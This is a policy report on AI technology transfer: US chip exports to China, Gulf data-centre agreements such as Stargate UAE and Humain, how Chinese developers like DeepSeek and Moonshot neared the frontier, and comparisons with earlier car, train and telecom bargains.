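The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell. According to price data from Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which is built around the B300, delivered 2.3 times as much computing performance per dollar as an H100 or H200 in late 2025. In the earlier bargains, foreign firms also preferred to offer technology they were about to replace.

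Older technology was worth more to the buyer in those cases than it is with AI chips. Shanghai Bell was still selling System-12 switches thirteen years after it started making them, and its engineers kept the skills. A country that relies on imported AI chips has to buy again every year, and the seller's government can change the terms, as Nvidia's Chinese customers have found repeatedly since 2022.

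### Should the United States sell?

Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The case for selling is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on an American supplier, and that their money will pay for American research instead of Huawei's. Controls may also have pushed China to move faster. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that they coincided with quicker Chinese chip production, but this is weak evidence that they caused it, because the Chinese state was already investing heavily in chips before 2022. Still, Hygon's growth after it lost AMD's help shows that a cut-off firm with a captive home market can do well.

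The best argument against selling Nvidia chips to China is that, if Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, they add to China's total supply instead of replacing Huawei chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes this argument and adds that Beijing would keep creating demand for Huawei whatever the United States sold. China's limits on H200 imports have since borne out the second point. China can become dependent on American chips only if its government allows it, and the government has chosen not to.

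The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, that would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. But three million was an upper bound. Ten buyers limited to 100,000 chips each could have bought at most one million, and far fewer reached the mainland.

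The money from H200 sales to China matters less than it may seem, at least for now. At $2.4 billion a quarter, it would come to about $10 billion a year, and Kress said Nvidia's revenue would not suffer because of a backlog of orders for newer chips. The rule on renting could cost far more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News. If that is right, Chinese customers have been paying for American research mainly through data centres in other countries.

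Those data centres also seem to have mattered more to Chinese AI than the H200 did. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. A lawyer it quotes thinks some of this training may have happened abroad. So the debate over H200 sales concerned a fairly small part of China's supply, and the renting rule will probably have a larger effect if BIS can enforce it. Enforcement will be difficult because a data centre has to know who ultimately owns its customers, and smugglers have already evaded simpler rules to move hundreds of thousands of chips.

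The supply argument may weaken by 2028. If Chinese memory makers meet their targets, Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting by then from the amount of HBM it can get to the performance of its chips. Huawei could then have chips to spare but lose buyers to Nvidia, so each American sale would be more likely to displace one of Huawei's. American sales would do more to hold Huawei back than they do in 2026, provided Beijing let the chips in.

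## Data centres in the Gulf: capital and energy in exchange for compute

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have needed American permission to buy the best AI chips since 2023, when the United States extended its export controls to the Gulf. Neither could bargain with access to its market as China did, because the UAE has only about 11 million people and Saudi Arabia about 35 million. But they have money, energy and land, which American AI companies need for data centres.

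The UAE and Saudi Arabia each work through their own company. The UAE's is G42 in Abu Dhabi, controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Saudi Arabia's is Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, founded in May 2025. The table compares their main agreements, including who holds the model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model.

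| | Microsoft and G42 (2024) | Stargate UAE (2025) | Humain (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host gives | A break with Chinese technology firms, security undertakings | Land, energy and capital, an end to AI ties with China, investment in American data centres | Land, energy and capital, security undertakings |
| The host receives | Microsoft's data centres, cloud services and training | A large computing cluster and access to OpenAI's models | Chips, and data centres with American partners |
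| Who runs the chips | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain and its partners, under US licences |
| Who holds the weights | The developers of each model | OpenAI | Foreign developers, and Humain for its own model |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Data centres running | First 200 megawatts (MW) entering tests | One 100 MW site under construction, another at tender |

### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration supported the partnership while tightening its chip rules, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding agreement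 on cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks after consulting the US and UAE governments.

In the UAE, the capital came from the foreign firm, Microsoft. The company says it will spend $15.2 billion there from 2023 to 2029, including about $10.1 billion on data centres. The UAE's main concession was giving up Chinese suppliers.

Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft brought chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. By the chips' official ratings, the total of 81,900 equals about 26,000 H100s, or 3% of what Huawei is making in 2026. Microsoft owns these chips and uses them to sell access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. G42 gained a partner and a cloud service, but no advanced chips of its own. When reporters asked in November 2025 whether G42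 would get them directly, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he thought this would be "part of G42's future", according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

### Stargate UAE

During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such project outside the United States. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

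In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE would finance or build American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. If a gigawatt costs the same in both countries and Emirati investors pay for all of it, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi commits them to about $60 billion.

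Permission for the chips came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which MEI, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish.

In July 2026 BIS went much further, allowing Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies to import advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return.

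The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply for approval again. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, according to Hancock (2026), *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. China capped foreign ownership of its car ventures to keep part of the business in local hands, whereas the United States is offering the UAE's leading AI company easier access to technology if it becomes American-owned.

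By early December 2026, G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, and they were entering testing, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That capacity would power roughly 64,000 chips, based on a Saudi plan for 27,000 chips on 84 MW (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026), or about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia is making in 2026. The full 5 GW would need 1.6 million chips, more than a quarter of a year's production, and could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

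The war has made the larger plan less certain. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened the Stargate site. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead with better protection, but say the UAE will probably spread the rest around the country and may put some of it underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

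### Humain

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, while the kingdom's data centres of all kinds had a combined 467 MW in early 2026. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain has begun building 100 MW on the Red Sea coast, due in 2028. A second 100 MW site, in Riyadh, was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

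In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog, breaks this down into $293 million for chips to fill about 25 MW and $373 million for grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW. The connections are a bet that chips will follow, and Saudi Arabia still needs American licences for them. At 27,000 chips for 84 MW, Humain's 2030 target would take about 610,000 chips, 17 times what the Commerce Department authorised in 2025. (Newer chips use more power each, so the real number would be lower.)

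Humain's best-known partners are American, including Nvidia, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Of the 84 MW that Humain plans to add with Nvidia, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In that part of the business, Saudi Arabia's role is closer to renting out facilities than to developing technology.

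Humain also plans a $10 billion venture fund that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the country. This is the nearest thing in the Gulf to a traditional market-access bargain, except that it offers companies capital instead of customers. Local employees could spread skills when they change jobs, as workers in the car ventures did. Renting Saudi computers would mainly bring in revenue, and a start-up can meet the fund's condition by doing that alone.

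### What the region can build for itself

In AI, the three steps of domestic capability are roughly operating data centres, adapting existing models, and training frontier models. The Gulf has clearly reached the first. G42's data-centre company builds and runs large sites, and in 2026 G42 agreed to install a supercomputer in India using chips from the American company Cerebras (Ghosh 2026, *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*).

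The region's models are evidence about the other two steps. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon in 2023. It trained the largest version, with 180 billion parameters (weights), from scratch. That version was among the best models anyone could download at the time, though it trailed OpenAI's GPT-4. Later Falcon models were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters by 2025, and some were specialised, such as the Falcon Arabic model that PubAffairs Bruxelles describes.

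Jais, also from 2023, is an Arabic and English model that a G42 company developed with Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The team trained the first version from scratch and based some later ones on Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Saudi researchers also built several early versions of Allam, the Arabic model that Humain now offers, on Llama 2.

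MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. They built it on Qwen 2.5, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported that it matched much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that about half the problems in one of the tests had been in its training data, which makes that result unreliable. MBZUAI has since trained its own base model and used it for a second K2 Think.

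These models put the region firmly on the second step, with some experience of the third. The UAE can train a model from scratch, which most countries can't, but none of these models is close to the leading American or Chinese systems of late 2026. Arabic is a sensible speciality because the largest developers have less reason to concentrate on it. The Arabic market resembles the rural market that Huawei and ZTE served first, except that improving a general model usually improves its Arabic too.

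The agreements also can't explain the early models, since Falcon and Jais both appeared before Microsoft invested in G42. The Falcon team rented computers from Amazon, and the Jais team used a Cerebras machine in California that G42 had paid for. A country can therefore train models without hosting the data centre. It can also benefit from Chinese research without an agreement with China, as the UAE did with K2 Think, which appeared four months after the UAE promised to end its AI ties there.

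Local compute might help more in future. In May 2025 press reports described a plan to send the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth, or up to 100,000, going to G42. That would be enough to train a leading model if G42 used the chips together, but it would also need people who could make good use of them.

Many of the people came from abroad. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, is a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and MBZUAI has research laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley. Recruiting abroad is a reasonable start, and SMIC learned chipmaking faster that way than Hua Hong did from its Japanese partner. But recruits can leave, and several engineers who had worked on Falcon went on to found Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris.

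### Whether the host gains

The strongest evidence of a benefit is in the use of AI. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that 59.4% of people in the UAE used generative AI, the highest share in the world. Stargate had not yet opened, so it cannot have caused this, but more local capacity should help meet the demand. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the first gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Local data centres can also keep sensitive records under local law. However, they do not guarantee local users priority, because the operator decides whom to serve and a foreign developer can withdraw its model.

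The evidence on jobs is weaker. In 2025 Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 nationalities, including nearly 100 engineers. It also counts 45,000 professionals at local partner firms, but not all of them owe their jobs to Microsoft. The company has promised to train a million people by the end of 2027, including 120,000 government employees and 175,000 students. This will probably raise productivity, but learning to use an AI assistant does not teach a civil servant to build one. The engineers and the researchers at Microsoft's Abu Dhabi laboratory matter more for domestic capability.

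Gulf states can also gain by owning shares in AI companies. Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, and more Gulf money may follow. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If AI companies become very profitable, the funds will profit even if local engineers learn nothing, much as SAIC earned half the profit on General Motors cars. But a fund can buy shares without building a data centre, so those returns should not be counted as a benefit of the campus.

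It is harder to predict who will have more bargaining power later. Once American companies have spent billions in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could threaten to raise their taxes or electricity prices, which is the hold-up problem that foreign carmakers once feared. But the UAE's own investment is in buildings and grid connections, which last for decades and cannot be moved, while chips soon become outdated. The UAE therefore needs new chips from the United States every year to stay competitive.

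The UAE has also given up its main alternative to American chips by excluding Huawei. China's railway ministry could reject Siemens because Alstom and Kawasaki were ready to sell. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that only the United States can supply advanced chips in large numbers, and argues that Washington should use this to win concessions. Huawei can't even meet demand in China, so the UAE probably gave up little compute. But it can no longer threaten to buy from Huawei instead, a threat that might have become more credible as Huawei's output grew.

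The Gulf data-centre deals make sense for a country with spare capital and energy that mainly wants to use AI and earn money from it. So far, they have done little to help such a country learn to build frontier models. Nobody has transferred a leading model's weights or training methods to G42 or Humain, and the published terms do not require it.

### Similar offers to other countries

Stargate UAE was the first project in OpenAI for Countries, which the company launched in May 2025. OpenAI offers governments versions of ChatGPT for local needs, support for start-ups and help with local data centres, and asks partner countries to invest in its American infrastructure. Norway followed with plans for a data centre that will run on hydropower. Other developers have made smaller agreements that involve no construction, such as Anthropic's trial of its Claude models with teachers in Iceland. These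 agreements require much less money from a country, but the developer can change or withdraw the service.

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of complete AI systems, in which groups of American companies would offer chips, models, security and applications as one package. Federal agencies can help with loans and diplomacy, which may matter to countries without a sovereign wealth fund. One stated aim is to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so the US is in effect asking buyers for something like the Gulf's break with China, though milder.

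A buyer can learn little from a package even if it works well. The chief engineer of the HJD-04 telephone switch learned from an imported switch that he could work on directly. Engineers in a country that buys AI as a remote service see only the model's answers. They would learn more from running the system themselves, and more still from models whose weights they can download and retrain.

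## How Chinese AI developers came close to the frontier

China never struck a market-access bargain over AI models, because neither side offered one. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies anywhere. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT and requires chatbots for the Chinese public to pass an official review. Yet Chinese firms make the strongest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) and are months behind the best American models. They must have acquired their knowledge without a bargain, so the case gives some idea of how much a bargain is worth when there are other ways to get the technology.

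### How far behind they are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that led the index from 2023 to 2025 was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some of them secret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reports a separate comparison for cybersecurity.

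| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | May 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models | since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| The same, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
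| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones has become nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the leading open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

The 93-day lag also depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. An average over many months, like Epoch AI's, is therefore more reliable than a single measurement.

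Gaps in points or percentages are harder to interpret. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, alongside a gap of 8 points. It also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take nearly seven months. Both can be true if the frontier has lately moved faster than its trend, or in jumps. Percentage gaps depend mostly on how the scale was built. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence then put it at a "record-low" 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi's 337 points in December were 8% below the 368 of the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

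The gap is wider on tests that are secret or that need long stretches of independent work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, gives one example. On average, Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the American models did so in about 20. But it finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four closed models had managed in earlier testing.

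In 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly three to four months on broad public tests and six to eight months on harder ones. The actual gap may be larger, since American developers have unreleased models. Progress was still faster than expected. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Kimi K3 until early 2027.

### DeepSeek and the chips it had

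DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was the first of these companies to alarm American investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. The fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the export controls of October 2022.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. By Raschka's count, R1 came 130 days after the first closed model to reach the same score. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the shock of its release took $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks.

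Much of the shock was about cost. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on, put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. That figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips.

DeepSeek's engineering was good. Its V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. Much of the training used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's cut-down H800s, which have slower links between chips because of an export control. To compensate, its engineers dedicated part of each processor to managing the traffic between chips.

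Epoch AI's estimates allow a broader comparison. Training compute is in trillions of trillions of operations:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
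| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |

Alibaba came within two points of Grok 4 in the same month with about a hundredth of the compute. But xAI is the extreme case, because it used far more compute than OpenAI and got less from it. Epoch AI also calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The fairest comparison is with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as Alibaba used. Alibaba's model scored more than five points higher, which is about five months of progress at the usual pace. OpenAI had little reason to give away its best work, though, so some of that gap probably reflects what it chose to release.

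Developing an AI capability also costs less when another company has already done it. The first company pays for all the failed experiments, and later developers know from the start that the capability is achievable. Some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese developers comes from this advantage.

Chinese developers want more compute. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for him, but the ban on advanced chips was. Models have grown since then. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its page, four times as many as V3. A model that size is hard to train without many good chips, which Chinese companies have bought, rented and smuggled.

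### Papers, code and weights

Most of what a developer needs to get started is public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Meta gave away PyTorch, the software most laboratories use to build models, and in 2023 released the weights of its Llama models. DeepSeek's first language model closely followed Llama's design.

Engineers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a paper because they can run and retrain the model. They still do not see its training data or the experiments that failed, so they can study the finished model more easily than they can learn how to build one.

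Moonshot is the clearest example of how borrowed and original ideas mix. According to She Zongming's commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the company listed the inventions behind Kimi K3 after critics accused it of copying. One was MuonClip, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. It extends Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan described on his blog in 2024. Another was Attention Residuals, which changes how information passes between a model's layers. It reworks the residual connection, which four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published in 2015. Moonshot's versions are real inventions, and few other companies could have made them work at that scale, but they started from openly published ideas.

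American developers also use Chinese ideas. In 2021, Su Jianlin, an engineer in Shenzhen, published a way to give a model each word's position in a sentence, and Meta used it in Llama. China's share of the most-cited AI papers is now 41%, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report.

American laboratories have meanwhile become more secretive. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, released in 2023, and it hid the reasoning steps of o1, the model that R1 set out to match. DeepSeek had to work out its own method for training a reasoning model, and then published it along with the weights. R1 is some of the best evidence that Chinese developers can do more than adapt foreign designs. It also shows how much a rival can learn from a product announcement, since OpenAI had already proved that the approach worked.

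Open weights now help spread technology among Chinese AI companies, as shared suppliers did among carmakers. Moonshot reused most of the design of DeepSeek's V3 for its Kimi K2 in 2025, without needing a contract with DeepSeek or any of its engineers. When one Chinese company publishes a good model, all the others can build on it, and so can foreign developers, such as the Emirati team that built K2 Think on an Alibaba model.

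### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. Microsoft wholly owned the lab and had no obligation to transfer technology. It wanted to hire China's computer scientists and to be on good terms with the government of a country where it hoped to sell software.

The laboratory did frontier research. Its 2015 paper on residual connections is among the most cited in science, and nearly every large AI model uses the technique. One of the paper's four authors, Kaiming He, left for Facebook in the United States, and the other three joined or founded Chinese companies.

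Wang Jian went from Microsoft Research Asia to Alibaba and built its cloud business. Zhang Hongjiang, one of the laboratory's founders, later chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which trained some of China's first large language models. Daya Guo, a lead author of the R1 paper, did his doctorate in a joint programme between the laboratory and a Chinese university.

These examples show that knowledge passed through the laboratory, but not how much. Nobody has compared its former staff and interns with similar people who never worked there, as Bai and colleagues compared carmakers. Many of the laboratory's recruits were already among the best students in China, and some would have gone to an American university instead. The laboratory probably mattered most in its first fifteen years, when few places in China did research at that level, whereas many did by the time DeepSeek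 was hiring.

Microsoft has since limited what the laboratory may work on, and The New York Times reported in 2024 that the company's executives had debated whether to close it.

### Researchers who never left

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University traced where about 200 of the researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers had studied and worked. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

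The study relied on publication records, which can miss a degree or job that led to no paper, so its figure for the share who never left China may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek also may not be typical, because it prefers to hire young graduates of Chinese universities. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, while Z.ai, another leading developer, came out of Tsinghua University, according to CAISI.

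Wider data point the same way. MacroPolo, an American think tank, looked at the authors of the strongest papers at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference:

| Top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Chinese researchers in America do not seem to have gone home in large numbers. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one, according to a late 2025 study from the Carnegie Endowment. The growth in the number of researchers in China seems to come mainly from people who stayed there after their studies, now that the country has good doctoral programmes and well-paid jobs for them.

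Training abroad therefore mattered a great deal for the generation that founded the companies and built the university departments, but less for the people who now do most of the work.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers openly distill their own large models into small ones that behave much like them. DeepSeek, for example, published several small models trained on R1's outputs. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models whose terms of service forbid it.

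OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against three Chinese developers, to which it traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from technical data about the requests, and that industry partners had seen similar patterns.

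In the autumn of 2026 the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA took up the issue of distillation, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts against it, according to She Zongming.

The Chinese companies deny that their models depend on distilling American ones. In material published with the R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from its own architecture. She Zongming also argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro still improved even though American companies had tightened their defences by the autumn.

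Some distillation almost certainly happened. Anthropic's figures are specific, and a company short of compute would have a strong reason to try it. But the accusers compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the numbers because only the accusers can see the full records.

It is harder to say how much distillation helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read, they would total 32 billion tokens, shared among three companies. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the exchanges could not have replaced even one such model's main training, the stage that uses most of the compute. Distillation would help most after that stage, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, write code and use tools, because a fairly small number of excellent examples can then change its behaviour a lot.

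The timing argument is weaker than it looks, because K3.1 Pro is an update of a July model and its developers could have gathered any outputs they wanted before the defences improved. The critics also argue from timing, noting that Chinese developers released no flagship model between late July and late October, just after the defences tightened. Two or three months is too short for either side to prove much.

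If the defences against distillation hold, they will allow a better test of how much it explains Chinese firms' progress. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of the crackdown on distillation, export controls and China's still immature chips. If distillation explains most of the firms' progress, the lag should grow well before the limits on renting chips have had time to affect it.

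### Money and rivals at home

Private money funded most of the leading developers. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek from its profits, and Moonshot raised money from Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai had some state investors, and in January 2026 it became the first large Chinese AI developer to list its shares. By July its market value was $65 billion, according to CAISI, about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million.

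These are small sums by American standards. Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in a year, according to Caixin Global. The Chinese state helped less directly, by paying for the universities that trained the engineers and by keeping ChatGPT out. That spared local chatbots a strong competitor, much as the rural market once gave Huawei room to sell cheap telephone switches. But Z.ai's revenue suggests that much of the money for catching up came from investors hoping for customers later, rather than from Chinese customers.

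Competition was probably the bigger help. No ministry had chosen one company for the others to catch up with. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier, against dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns in the lead. CAISI also noted the growing number of Chinese firms at the open-weight frontier when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In 2024 DeepSeek priced a new model so low that Alibaba and others cut their own prices within days.

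Rivalry also helps explain why so many Chinese developers publish their weights. A little-known company that foreign customers may not trust with their data can win users by letting them run the model themselves. It can also undercut the leaders on price. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and finished ahead of it in one ranking of text models. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the American bet on frontier models could lose ground to this cheaper alternative.

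### The routes that needed an open market

Papers and downloadable weights reached China without any Chinese concession, and would have done so even if Microsoft and Nvidia had never done business there. Chinese students needed visas and university places to study in the United States. Chinese developers could distill an American model as long as it was on sale somewhere in the world.

Chinese developers did depend on trade for chips. DeepSeek could not have trained V3 when it did without its H800s, because no Chinese company could then have supplied enough chips of that quality. According to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China is still more exposed than the United States to disruption in the semiconductor supply chain.

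Microsoft's laboratory also depended on a foreign company being free to set up in Beijing, hire whom it liked and let people leave for local firms. Chinese officials welcomed it without demanding a joint venture. If they had insisted on a Chinese co-owner with rights to the research, Microsoft might well have kept its best projects in the United States, as the carmakers did with their newest engines.

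## How AI compares with cars, trains and switches

Chinese AI developers came close to the frontier without a market-access bargain, while the state-owned carmakers spent almost forty years in one and never reached the frontier in petrol cars. The table compares both with the other cases. Its steps of domestic capability are producing a given design, adapting it, and designing the next one. The last column is a judgement, and the evidence for it is much better for cars than for the other cases.

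| Case | Buyer | Competing suppliers | Technology offered | What local firms already knew | Step reached | What the bargain caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars, 1983–2022 | Households | Many, but many Chinese carmakers courted them | Mostly older models | Almost nothing | Produce | About a tenth of the partners' quality gains |
| High-speed trains, from 2004 | One ministry | Four | Near the frontier | How to build prototypes | Design | A lot, though orders and research money helped |
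| Telephone switches, from 1984 | One ministry | Several | Modern | Older types of switch | Adapt (Shanghai Bell), design (Huawei and ZTE) | Probably a few years' head start |
| Memory chips with NEC, 1990s | Many chip users | Three bidders | A few years old | Little, after failed state projects | Produce, with Japanese help | Little besides the plant |
| Processors from AMD, from 2016 | Server buyers, with state encouragement | Two | New when licensed | Some chip design | Adapt | Most of Hygon's starting point |
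| McDonnell Douglas airliners, from 1985 | State airlines | Three | In current production | How to build one airliner, the Y-10 | Produce | Assembly skills and tooling |
| AI chips for China, from 2025 | Internet companies, if two governments agree | Two, with Nvidia far ahead | One generation old | Chip design, but not the best manufacturing | None, only use | More compute |
| Gulf data centres, from 2024 | State-backed companies | Several, all American | Frontier chips | How to train mid-sized models | Adapt, with some design | Little of the modelling skill |
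| Chinese AI models | No bargain | None | Public papers and weights | A lot, from universities and companies | Design | Nothing |

Where Chinese firms learned to design the next generation of a product, their engineers had worked on the problem before foreign help arrived, and someone kept funding research afterwards. This was true of the train makers and of Huawei, which hired engineers who already had that experience. Prior experience was not enough on its own. The Shanghai aircraft factory had built a whole airliner before McDonnell Douglas came, but it never moved beyond assembly.

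The Shanghai factory had no product it was free to change. The same was true of the car ventures, which built whatever the foreign partner had designed, and of Hua Hong while NEC ran its plant. Huawei could decide what to make next, and so could the train makers once they had learned to build the imported designs under the contracts.

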